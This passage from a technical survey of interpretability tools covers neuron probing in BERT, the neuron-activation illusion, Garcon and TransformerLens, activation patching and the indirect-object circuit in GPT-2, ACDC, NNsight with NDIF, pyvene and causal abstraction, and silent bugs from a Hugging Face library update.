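Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) later tested this in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, using a variant of the method that allows negative numbers in some of the tables. They found that related concepts share combinations of neurons. According to a later version of the paper, *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, the factors steered Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 better than patterns from sparse autoencoders did. Grouping neurons by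 factorization was evidently a sound idea, but these results don't confirm the particular factors in Alammar's example.

NeuroX and Ecco both offered interactive displays of neurons, but few similar tools followed. Years later, *ConceptTracer* (2026) describes work on individual neurons as underexplored and identifies only one current application for exploring a model's representations interactively, Neuronpedia, which focuses on sparse-autoencoder features.

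### Parts of speech in BERT

Alammar also used Ecco to measure how well probes could read parts of speech from BERT's hidden states and feed-forward neurons. Many researchers had trained such probes on the hidden states, but Alammar knew of none who had tried the neurons. The data were 10,000 English tokens from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts with grammatical labels, with about two-thirds for training and the rest for testing. For each of BERT's 12 layers, Alammar trained separate linear probes on the hidden states and the 3,072 neurons, and averaged the results of five trials.

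A probe can score well by memorizing that "cabinet" is a noun. To measure this, Alammar trained a new probe on a control task that gives words random parts of speech, which can only be learned by memorization. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones, so a high value suggests that the probe found grammatical information in the activations. The table gives results for some layers, counted from 0.

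| Layer | Neurons: accuracy (%) | Neurons: selectivity | Hidden states: accuracy (%) | Hidden states: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | – | – | 87.6 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 93.3 | 14.8 | 93.6 | 17.9 |
| 2 | 87.3 | 35.9 | 94.2 | 20.9 |
| 3 | 84.7 | 34.6 | 94.7 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 94.2 | 18.9 | 94.9 | 27.5 |
| 11 | 87.9 | 36.5 | 89.0 | 36.7 |

The control is necessary because the probe can score well even on random labels. On the embeddings, it reached 87.6% accuracy with the part-of-speech labels and 81.5% with random ones. In most layers, the neurons did nearly as well as the hidden states, so the feed-forward parts contain information about parts of speech.

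The exceptions are layers 2 and 3, where accuracy on the neurons drops to 87.3% and then 84.7% while accuracy on the hidden states keeps rising. Alammar suggests that different feed-forward parts may hold different pieces of grammatical information, which the model then assembles in its hidden states.

The selectivity scores suggest another reading, that the neurons in layers 2 and 3 lost much more information about which word is present than about its part of speech. From layer 1 to layer 2, accuracy fell by 6 points on real labels but by about 27 on random labels, from 78.5% to 51.4%. Both accuracies recover abruptly at layer 4, so the dip could also come from some property of these activations that makes a probe harder to train.

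The rising accuracy of the hidden states is also unsurprising, because they keep what earlier layers added and receive each layer's attention output. As with other probes, these scores don't show whether BERT uses the information.

### Neuron 221

The most important warning about neuron displays is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, by Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google (2021). They tested the common practice of inferring what a neuron detects from the sentences that activate it most. They ran 624,712 texts from four collections through BERT-base, without fine-tuning, and recorded the final hidden state of the special token that opens every BERT input. The paper's "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of this vector, not the feed-forward neurons that Ecco displays.

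The sentences that most activated neuron 221 differed in subject between collections of text. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, they included several about the meaning of a song. In 58,645 passages from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In a sample of 198,085 sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of a pocket or briefcase. The fourth collection was a random selection from Wikipedia. A researcher who looked only at the Quora questions would probably have concluded that the neuron responds to songs.

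To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues had people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were random or the ones that activated a neuron most. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 neuron sets, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. The sentences that activate a neuron therefore have something in common. But the patterns changed with the collection the sentences came from, and each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

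The annotators also judged sets for random directions, which mix all 768 coordinates in arbitrary proportions. Both found a pattern in 27 of these 33 sets, about the same share as for neurons. Because most random directions show one too, a clear pattern among a neuron's top sentences is not evidence that the neuron is a special unit of meaning.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for this illusion:

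- Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's vector space. A simple linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from.
- BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences that lie furthest in any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to share a topic, even if the direction itself has no meaning.
- People are good at seeing patterns. Some annotators found about one for every two directions they looked at, while another found more than one per direction.

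Unusual sentences also contribute to the illusion. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most distant 1% of the Quora questions accounted for 48% of all top places. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed these questions.

They did find some directions with a stable meaning. They sorted the sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single collection, this was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It was true in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs. That is still far more than chance would produce, but a researcher with only one collection couldn't tell these pairs from those whose pattern didn't hold in the other collections.

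The study covers one model and one vector per text, with only an informal look at earlier layers. It doesn't show that feed-forward neurons behave the same way. But readers can draw the same inference from NeuroX's lists of top words, and Alammar's pronoun factor comes from one passage of one novel. Running the factorization again on news stories and forum posts would be an easy check.

In *Ecco*, Alammar similarly says that visualizations can build intuition, but that researchers should treat them as a starting point for falsifiable hypotheses. "Neuron 221 detects questions about songs" is such a hypothesis. If it is true, these questions will activate the neuron more than any other kind of sentence, and a second collection of texts is enough to test that. Showing that the neuron matters to the model's output would take an experiment that changes the neuron's value. NeuroX had functions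 for this in 2019, but the wrapper that Alammar describes only collects activations.

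## Garcon and TransformerLens: editing a model's internal activations

Editing a model's internal activations became the main operation in mechanistic interpretability. Researchers want to recover the algorithm a model has learned, and they need experiments to check that the model uses each step they propose.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, recovered such an algorithm from a tiny one-layer Transformer. The model had learned addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. A saliency map for this sum could at best highlight both numbers. Nanda and colleagues found that the model turns each number into an angle and adds by rotation. Turning 100/113 of the way round a circle and then another 50/113 ends at 37/113. The model does this at five frequencies *k*, and its score for each possible answer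 *c* is roughly

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k (a+b-c)}{113}\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

All five cosines reach their maximum at the correct answer and tend to cancel elsewhere. The formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the model's scores. When the researchers removed the five frequencies, the model's accuracy fell to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. The result applies to the networks they trained. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports later findings that other training settings can produce quite different mechanisms for the same task.

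Nobody could do this for everything a language model does, so researchers studied one narrow behaviour at a time. They still needed software that could access any value in the model.

### Garcon

In December 2021, Anthropic described Garcon, its internal tool for editing a model's activations. Researchers can attach PyTorch hooks to a small model in a notebook, but Anthropic's largest models didn't fit on a single computer, and there was no obvious way to use a notebook with a model spread over several machines (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021).

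Garcon runs the model on a server, and the researcher connects to it from a notebook. The model contains named "probe points", such as the neurons of layer 4. The researcher writes a short Python function and attaches it to one of these points. When the model reaches the point, Garcon passes the function the current values and a place to save data. If the function returns nothing, the model continues with the current values. If it returns new values, the model uses those instead. Switching off a neuron therefore takes a function of about two lines, and the researcher doesn't need to know which machine holds the layer.

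The function runs on the server because the activations are often too large to send back. Even GPT-2 small has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, so a text of 1,024 tokens produces about 38 million neuron activations, or 150 megabytes at four bytes each. A million such texts would produce 150 terabytes. A researcher who only wants the ten tokens that activate each neuron most can have the function keep a running list of at most 368,640 entries. Elhage and colleagues say that returning all the activations would take orders of magnitude longer.

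Garcon was only about 1,000 lines of code, though it relied heavily on Anthropic's existing systems. Elhage and colleagues report that they came to use it for essentially all their interpretability work. It helped even with models small enough to run in a notebook, because a server can keep a model loaded between experiments. Researchers elsewhere could copy the design but not the software, because it depended on Anthropic's own model code.

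### One implementation for many models

Neel Nanda, who had worked on Garcon, left Anthropic and began independent research. Good open-source software existed for using and training language models, but Nanda found very little for studying their internals, so he built TransformerLens. It was released in 2022 and first called EasyTransformer. Nanda credits Garcon with inspiring its core features.

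TransformerLens is built around `HookedTransformer`, a single Transformer implementation that can reproduce many models. When a user loads GPT-2 small, the library copies the published weights into this implementation. The user can then run an experiment written for one model on another by changing the model name.

The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* uses this to search for induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text. If "Michael Jordan" appears early in an article, an induction head at a later "Michael" attends to "Jordan". Nanda gives GPT-2 small 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and measures how much attention each head pays to the token 49 places back, which followed the current token's first appearance. Head 5 in layer 5 scores very highly. Because the tokens are random, grammar and meaning can't explain the pattern, though they could in a BertViz drawing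 of an ordinary sentence. The same code then finds induction heads in DistilGPT-2.

Like Garcon's probe points, the hook points in TransformerLens surround individual activations. Standard PyTorch hooks attach to whole layers and can access only their inputs and outputs. In TransformerLens, a user can read or replace the queries, keys, values, attention scores and attention weights separately, without the changes to model code that BertViz's neuron view needed.

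To read activations, users can call `run_with_cache`, which runs the model once and stores every activation under its name. The stored activations can fill the memory when the text is long or the model is large, so users can restrict the cache to certain names and stop the run after a chosen layer.

Users can change activations with `run_with_hooks`, which attaches functions called hooks for one run and then removes them. If the run crashes, a hook can stay attached and silently alter the next experiment, so the notebook's advice is to clear all hooks when results look odd.

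The notebook's simplest experiment switches off one head in the first layer by setting its value vectors to zero. It is labeled head 7 in the text, but the code changes head 8. On one sentence, the model's average loss per token rises from 3.999 to 5.453, which means the typical probability of the correct token falls from about 1 in 55 to 1 in 233.

That is a large effect for one of 144 heads, but the head may never normally output zero. Later layers could depend on its usual output even if that output carries no information about this particular sentence. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results from setting outputs to zero, so they replaced a head's output with its average over similar sentences.

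### Folding in layer normalization

TransformerLens also rewrites the weights as it loads them. Before each part of a GPT-2 layer reads a hidden state, the model applies layer normalization, the rescaling step mentioned in earlier sections. It subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned number in γ and adds a learned number from β. Then comes a matrix *W* and a bias *b*. If $\hat{x}$ is the vector after the subtraction and division,

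$$(\hat{x} \odot \gamma + \beta)\,W + b \;=\; \hat{x}\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W\big) + (\beta W + b)$$

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The two sides are equal, so the library can store the bracketed terms on the right as a new matrix and bias and drop γ and β. For example, let $\hat{x}$ = (1, −1), γ = (2, 1), β = (0, 1), *b* = 0, and let *W* be a single column with entries 3 and 4. On the left, the rescaled vector is (2, 0) and the result is 6. On the right, the new column is (6, 4), the new bias is 4, and the result is 6 − 4 + 4 = 6.

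Folding the weights leaves a researcher with two fewer sets of numbers to track when tracing how a head affects a word's score. Only the division by the standard deviation can't be folded into a matrix, because it depends on the input, so the library gives the standard deviation its own hook point.

Folding also exposes a per-token bias that is hard to see in the original weights. GPT-2's output step has no bias of its own, but folding turns the β of the final normalization into one, with a value for every token in the vocabulary. Common tokens get large values, such as 7.03 for the comma, while very rare ones get about −3.8. "John" gets 2.90 and "Mary" gets 1.60, so if nothing else favoured either name, GPT-2 would assign "John" 3.7 times the probability of "Mary".

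### Activation patching on one sentence

The best-known test sentence in this literature is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Activation patching locates the information behind this choice by comparing the sentence with a second one that calls for "John", "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Researchers call the first sentence clean and the second corrupted. The two differ in only one token, so every position in one has a counterpart in the other.

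The measure is the logit difference Δ, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean sentence and store its activations. Suppose that Δ is 4.
2. Run it on the corrupted sentence. Suppose that Δ is −3, so the model now prefers "John".
3. Run the corrupted sentence again, but replace one activation with the stored clean value.
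4. Compute how much of the clean result this restores:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In TransformerLens, the third step takes a few lines:

```python
def patch(state, hook):
    state[:, pos] = clean_cache[hook.name][:, pos]
    return state

logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    corrupted, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.9.hook_resid_pre", patch)])
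```

Here `hook_resid_pre` is the hidden state that enters a layer, and `pos` is the position to patch. The table gives invented results for five such patches, with layers numbered from 0.

| Hidden state replaced | Δ after patching | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| "store", entering layer 0 | −3.0 | 0 |
| The third name, entering layer 0 | 4.0 | 1 |
| The third name, entering layer 9 | −2.3 | 0.1 |
| The final "to", entering layer 0 | −3.0 | 0 |
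| The final "to", entering layer 9 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

The layer 0 values follow from the setup, because a hidden state at that point contains only the token and its position. Patching the third name there amounts to giving the model the clean sentence, and patching any other word changes nothing. The later rows are more informative. They show that by layer 9, most of what distinguishes the two sentences has moved from the name to the final "to", where the model makes its prediction. The recoveries of 1 and 0.8 can both be high because they measure the same information before and after it moves.

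The notebook's version uses the prompt "After John and Mary went to the store ...". With "John" as the correct name, the logit difference is 4.276 for the clean sentence and −2.738 for the corrupted one. Nanda patches every position at every layer, in about 200 runs, and finds that the information stays on the third name until heads in layers 7 and 8 move it to the last token.

If GPT-2 treated the two names alike, these differences would be equal and opposite. Instead, their average is about 0.77 in favour of "John", the direction expected from the output bias. This constant offset doesn't distort the recovery score, because it adds the same amount to all three differences and cancels in both subtractions. It would distort the results of a study that used only the clean sentence.

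A high recovery shows that an activation carries what differs between the two prompts. The experiment can't reveal anything they share, including how the model recognizes names or predicts a recipient after "to". The choice of corrupted sentence therefore determines what the experiment can find. The notebook credits the technique to Kevin Meng and David Bau, but Vig and colleagues had already swapped activations between sentences in a 2020 causal mediation study.

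### The 26-head circuit

Wang and colleagues generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, because a single sentence is weak evidence for claims about a model. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The study's code ran on an early version of TransformerLens.

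They worked backwards from the output with a refined form of patching, called path patching, that changes only what one component passes directly to another. First they found the heads that directly affect the scores of the names, then the heads that influence those, and so on. They ended up with a circuit of 26 heads, which carries out roughly this procedure:

- Some heads detect that a name has occurred before, here "John".
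- Others tell the next group to ignore the repeated name.
- "Name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues looked at attention patterns mostly after an intervention had singled out a head, whereas Vig in 2019 had started from the visualization. On average, the name movers put 59% of their attention on the correct name. To check that these heads copy what they attend to, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. For all three name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

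Two findings make such experiments harder to interpret. A few heads push against the correct answer, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. And when the researchers switched off the name movers, "backup" heads that had done little before took over the copying. So even if switching off a head has no effect, that head may still have been contributing.

Wang and colleagues cited the dispute over attention and the BERT neuron illusion as reasons to test their own explanation. They asked whether the circuit performs the task as well as the full model, whether it contains every head involved and whether any of its heads are unnecessary. The circuit did better than a simpler one but failed the hardest tests. They also left the feed-forward layers unexplained, although the model can't do the task when all of them after the first are switched off.

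### Automating the search with ACDC

Finding these heads took a long series of patching experiments, each planned by hand. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) reviewed several such studies and found the same three steps in each. Researchers choose a behaviour and a dataset and measure for studying it, decide how finely to divide the model, and patch repeatedly to discard the parts that don't matter to the behaviour. Their program, ACDC, automates the third step. TransformerLens lists the study among research involving the library.

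ACDC treats the model as a network of components joined by edges, where an edge carries one component's output to another. It starts with all the edges and works from the output back to the input. For each edge, it replaces what the edge carries with the value from a corrupted prompt. Let *D*(*H*) be the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the remaining circuit *H*, averaged over the prompts. ACDC removes edge *e* for good if

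$$D(H \setminus e) - D(H) < \tau$$

where τ is a threshold set by the user. A higher threshold leaves a smaller circuit.

One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. An earlier team had worked out the circuit for this task by hand. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the manual circuit, and they covered all five types of component the earlier team had described. Such close agreement is very unlikely by chance, but it doesn't show that the manual circuit was complete. Conmy and colleagues point out that human researchers probably include some unnecessary edges and miss important ones.

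The program was less dependable elsewhere. On the sentences about Mary and John, it missed the heads that push against the correct answer unless the threshold was very low, and it missed them altogether when it optimized the logit difference. On two toy models with known algorithms, it did poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. For one task, the order in which it tested the edges changed the outcome. Backup heads suggest that this can happen when two edges can each do the same job, because removing the first doesn't hurt performance but makes the second essential.

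*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that ACDC's original code failed on Pythia models in preliminary tests, and uses a different implementation. With this implementation, ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy on models above 160 million parameters. Circuits of the same size from EAP-IG, which ranks edges by gradients, kept only 2% to 15%. ACDC takes many more runs because it tests each edge with an actual intervention, but the extra runs were clearly worthwhile here.

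### The cost of reimplementing models

Most of these studies used GPT-2 small or smaller models, which suited TransformerLens. Newer designs were harder to support because someone had to reimplement each one in `HookedTransformer`, and any small difference from the original could cause errors. The shared code also became hard to read, as TransformerLens' *Getting Started* acknowledges, and Nanda wrote a separate, cleaner version of GPT-2 for people who wanted to understand it.

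By 2025 the delay had become a serious problem. Bryce Meyer, then the maintainer, sought money for a redesign through the funding site Manifund. One supporter there counted over 500 public code repositories that relied on the library. Version 2 could load about 200 models.

TransformerLens 3.0 came out on April 17, 2026. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) says that adding new models was the biggest problem with earlier versions and describes the replacement, `TransformerBridge`, which runs Hugging Face's own code for a model. A small adapter for each architecture records which parts of that code are the embedding, the attention heads and so on, and the bridge attaches hook points with standard names. At release, the bridge had adapters for 48 architectures, covering about 9,000 models, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek. NNsight, another library for interventions, also runs a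 model's original code.

The project compares each adapter's output with Hugging Face's and publishes a table of the models it has verified, but a model can count as supported without having been checked. Support for Mamba, a design without attention, was still a rough proof of concept.

Old code still runs, but moving it to the bridge can change the results. The bridge keeps the original weights and doesn't fold in layer normalization unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. Without that call, GPT-2's output step has no bias term, and the preference for "John" no longer appears where the notebook measures it, although the model is the same. TransformerLens's migration guide calls this the biggest change in behaviour. Researchers who compare activations across versions need to know which weights each experiment used.

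The new design also makes the library more dependent on Hugging Face, one of whose updates had broken part of AllenNLP. The bridge still has to redo part of a calculation itself at some hook points. The commit log in a mirror of the repository, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, records that the bridge's version of an attention step once rotated vectors differently from the original and gave slightly wrong values. Wrapping a model therefore makes such errors rarer but doesn't rule them out. The same log lists many new adapters co-written with Claude Fable 5, in line with Larson's plan to have Claude draft them. It also lists support for running the bridge on several GPUs, which was missing at release.

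### TransformerLens models in LIT

TransformerLens includes a wrapper that displays its models in LIT, Google's Learning Interpretability Tool. A user loads a model, passes it to `HookedTransformerLIT`, and starts a server or opens LIT inside a notebook. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.lit package*, LIT then receives the most probable next tokens, the attention weights of every head, embeddings from the model's layers, and the gradients for saliency maps. The wrapper also supplies the token embedding table that HotFlip needs to suggest word swaps.

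It fills in the specs that a LIT user would otherwise have to write, but it only passes values out for display. A researcher who notices an interesting head in LIT has to go back to TransformerLens to patch it.

The package comes with a generator for sentences like the one about Mary and John. Its only template repeats the first name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a book to", so a model could get every sentence right by always picking the second name. Wang and colleagues' example repeats the second name instead, and a proper test of the behaviour needs sentences of both kinds.

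The wrapper raises an error for any class other than `HookedTransformer`, so it doesn't work with models loaded through the new bridge. TransformerLens' *Model Tables* lists `HookedTransformer` as deprecated and says it will be removed in the next major version. Unless someone adapts the wrapper to the bridge, it won't be able to display any models in that version.

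## NNsight and pyvene: interventions on the original model code

NNsight, from a team at Northeastern University, and pyvene, mostly from Stanford, supported interventions on published model code years before TransformerLens 3.0 adopted the idea. Both leave the model as it is and attach the experiment from outside. NNsight users write the experiment in a few lines of Python, while pyvene users describe it in a fixed format.

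### A block of Python inside the forward pass

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, introduce the library with an edit to Llama 3.1 8B. Setting three neurons in layer 16 to 10 makes the model invert its meaning, so that it continues "The truth is the" with a word such as "lie":

```python
from nnsight import LanguageModel

lm = LanguageModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B")
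mlp = lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj

with lm.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    mlp.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    out = lm.output.save()
```

`down_proj` is the last matrix of the feed-forward part, so its input is the layer's neuron activations. The index `-1` selects the last token. With ordinary PyTorch hooks, the same edit takes six lines, including one to remove the hook, instead of three.

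The indented block looks like normal code, but in the 2024 design none of it runs when Python reaches it:

1. Inside the block, `mlp.input` stands for a value that the model hasn't computed yet. NNsight records each operation on it.
2. At the end of the block, NNsight has a graph of these operations. The graph also records where they read values from the model and where they write values back.
3. The model runs, and NNsight carries out each operation as soon as the values it needs exist.
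4. The researcher gets back only the values marked with `.save()`.

An experiment can use a value from layer 3 to change layer 10, but not the reverse, since that would create a loop. A researcher can save the graph as a text file and send it to another computer.

Later versions instead capture the code in the block and run it in a separate thread, according to NDIF's *nnsight* page for version 0.6.2. The thread waits whenever it needs a value the model hasn't computed yet. The code therefore handles actual numbers rather than stand-ins, but it must request them in the order the model computes them. Code that tries to access layer 5 and then layer 2 fails because the model has already run layer 2.

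Unlike standard PyTorch hooks, NNsight can also access the steps inside a module. It does this by rewriting the module's code when the user requests those steps. It works on any PyTorch network, not just Transformers.

### Sharing large models through NDIF

The `remote=True` in the example sends the experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large models loaded on a cluster of GPUs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built NDIF because a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory and so must be spread over several machines.

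The NNsight paper surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gets 25%. The cost of running larger models is one likely reason. But researchers may also choose small models because they are easier to understand, and a shared service for running large models wouldn't change that.

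Anthropic's Garcon had also run experiments on a server, but it ran any Python the researcher wrote. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider this unsafe when strangers share a model, so each Garcon user needs a separate copy. Many NDIF users share one model. An edit applies only to the run that requested it, and users work with a copy of the model's weights. This safety argument depends on the recorded graph and would need to be restated for a design that runs the researcher's code directly.

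NDIF can't provide access to models whose owners keep the weights secret. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say it is technically feasible for companies to offer the same kind of access to their own models, and invite them to do so.

### Loading and patching times

The paper compares NNsight with TransformerLens, pyvene and baukit (a set of utilities by David Bau) on a machine with four H100 GPUs. The patching test used a batch of 32 sentences like the one about Mary and John. The table gives times in seconds for two of the three models.

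| Library | Loading GPT-2 XL | Loading Llama 3.1 8B | Patching GPT-2 XL | Patching Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.1 | 4.5 | 0.073 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 3.1 | 5.7 | 0.074 | 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 | 20.6 | 0.205 | 0.332 |
| NNsight | 3.5 | 6.0 | 0.073 | 0.335 |

TransformerLens took about three times as long to load a model, probably because it converted the weights to its own format. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe patching times as comparable for all models, although TransformerLens was nearly three times slower on GPT-2 XL. On Llama the differences are too small to matter. They conclude that researchers with their own hardware should choose a library for its features rather than its speed.

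NDIF saves loading time because its models are already in memory, but sending the experiment over the network adds a roughly constant delay. In tests on models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, NDIF was faster for those with about 3 billion or more.

They also compared NDIF with Petals, which spreads a model over volunteers' computers. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text prediction, but NDIF was much faster at patching. Petals has to send hidden states to the user, who edits them and sends them back. For 32 sentences of 20 tokens, with 8,192 two-byte coordinates per token, the hidden states take up about 10 megabytes. Sending them takes about 0.17 seconds each way at the test network's 60 megabytes per second. NDIF does the edit on the server and can return just 32 logit differences.

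None of these tests involved a service with many paying users. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes a system for running probes and interventions on live traffic, for example to detect jailbreaks. Blum and colleagues find TransformerLens and NNsight too slow for this, and report overheads up to a hundred times lower for their own system. A company that wants to check every request needs that speed, but few researchers need it for an experiment on a few thousand sentences.

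### Interventions as a saved configuration

Stanford's library treats the intervention itself as the thing to store. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, have the user fill in a short form (Zhengxuan Wu, the first author, is not the Wu who worked on Errudite):

```python
config = pv.IntervenableConfig({
    "layer": 8,
    "component": "block_output",
    "intervention_type": pv.VanillaIntervention})
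model = pv.IntervenableModel(config, model=gpt2)
```

This configuration prepares GPT-2 for a swap of hidden states after layer 8. The user supplies a base text, such as "The capital of Spain is", a source text, such as "The capital of Italy is", and the position to swap. Other interventions set values to zero, add a vector, or only collect activations for a probe. The user can save the configuration and model together and upload them to the Hugging Face Hub, where a colleague can load the same altered model without rebuilding it from a notebook.

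A pyvene configuration can contain several interventions. In one example, Wu and colleagues took the hidden state of "language" from "The language of Spain is" and the hidden state of "Italy" from "The capital of Italy is". They put both into "The capital of Spain is", and "Italian" appeared among GPT-2's top five predictions. The format also works for recurrent networks. A hook on such a network fires at every word, so pyvene counts the steps and intervenes only at the chosen one.

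To show that the format can express a full study, Wu and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment by Kevin Meng and others in about 20 lines of code. They added noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" in a sentence about its location, then restored GPT-2 XL's activations a few at a time to see which ones brought back the answer. Their maps of these effects matched those from the original experiment.

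### Causal abstraction

pyvene grew out of research on causal abstraction, which asks whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) is an early paper in this line of work. The test is to make the same change in the algorithm and in the network and compare the results.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two before the third. For 1, 2 and 3, the intermediate sum is 3 and the answer is 6. For 4, 5 and 6, the intermediate sum is 9. The researcher copies the activation that supposedly holds the intermediate sum from the network's second run into its first. If the hypothesis is right, the network answers 12, because it adds the third number, 3, to 9.

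A network's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which its output matches the algorithm's. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses it to measure partial matches. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that answers every normal input correctly but fails under some swaps, so the proposed algorithm, matched to the network in that way, doesn't describe how the network gets its answers.

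The same paper introduces a search for the right place to swap, which pyvene includes as a trainable intervention. A sum or a gender may be spread over many coordinates, so the search looks for a direction *u* of length 1 in the hidden state *h* and swaps only the part that lies along it:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \left(u \cdot h_{\text{source}} - u \cdot h_{\text{base}}\right) u$$

Training leaves the model alone and adjusts *u* until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. (A related method, from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), trains the network instead, so that it acquires the chosen structure.)

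Wu and colleagues compared this search with ordinary probes on Pythia-6.9B, using sentences such as "Sarah walked because she". The probes predicted the name's gender with 100% accuracy from almost every layer and position, while the trained swaps changed the pronoun at far fewer of them. With only 57 names, however, the probes may have reached that accuracy by memorizing which ones are female.

Trained swaps can be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that swapping along an arbitrary direction can falsely suggest that one has found where a model stores something. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is −1 for men and 1 for women, but later layers ignore it. The second strongly affects the pronoun but is always 0 in normal use. If *u* points halfway between the two axes, swapping the component along *u* from a woman's (1, 0) into a man's (−1,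 0) gives (0, 1). The pronoun changes because the swap gave the second coordinate a value it never normally takes. A search that rewards successful swaps may well settle on such a direction.

The problem remains even with curved or more complex mappings instead of directions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) warns that the mapping between network and algorithm can become so entangled that it gives little intuition about what the network does.

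### Uniform names or the original numbers

Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, describes a trade-off between libraries that reimplement each model and those that wrap the original. A reimplementation, such as the older TransformerLens, uses the same component names for every model but may behave slightly differently from the original. NNsight wraps the original model, so it preserves the behaviour but also keeps the original names. The list of layers, for example, is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama, so researchers have to change their code when they switch models.

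Small numerical differences can arise even when the mathematics is identical. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compares a textbook version of attention, which rounds the attention weights before using them, with faster versions that keep them at higher precision. At 32-bit precision, every logit agrees to within 0.0001. The differences are larger in BF16, a 16-bit format that holds only two or three significant digits. This hardly matters for the sentences about Mary and John, where the right name usually leads by a wide margin, but it can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied.

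Wrapping doesn't entirely avoid this. The fast versions of attention never store the attention weights, so reading them through nnterp requires switching to the slower textbook version, which can slightly change the model's output in BF16. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with a small Qwen model on a fast serving engine. Most observation points left the output identical to the last bit, but reading the queries or keys changed it slightly in BF16 because doing so interrupted an optimization.

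### The Hugging Face 4.54 update

A wrapper also inherits every change to the code underneath. Before version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library, the layers of Llama and Qwen returned a tuple whose first item was the hidden states, but since then they have returned the hidden states directly. According to Dumas, the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

The bugs were silent because `output[0]` is valid in both cases. With a tuple, it means the hidden states of all the texts in the batch. Without one, it means the hidden states of the first text. What happens next depends on how the researcher wrote the rest of the line:

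| Code | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| `output[0][:] = 0` | Clears every text | Clears only the first text |
| `output[0][:, -1] = 0` | Clears the last token of every text | Clears the last coordinate of each token in the first text |
| `output[0][:, -1, :] = 0` | Clears the last token of every text | Stops with an error |

Only the third line alerts the researcher. Suppose patching a layer should raise the logit difference from −3 to 4 in each of 32 prompts. After the update, the patch works in only one prompt, and the other 31 stay at −3. The average logit difference is then about −2.78, and the recovery falls from 1 to 0.03. The researcher would reasonably conclude that the layer carries almost none of the information, even though it carries all of it.

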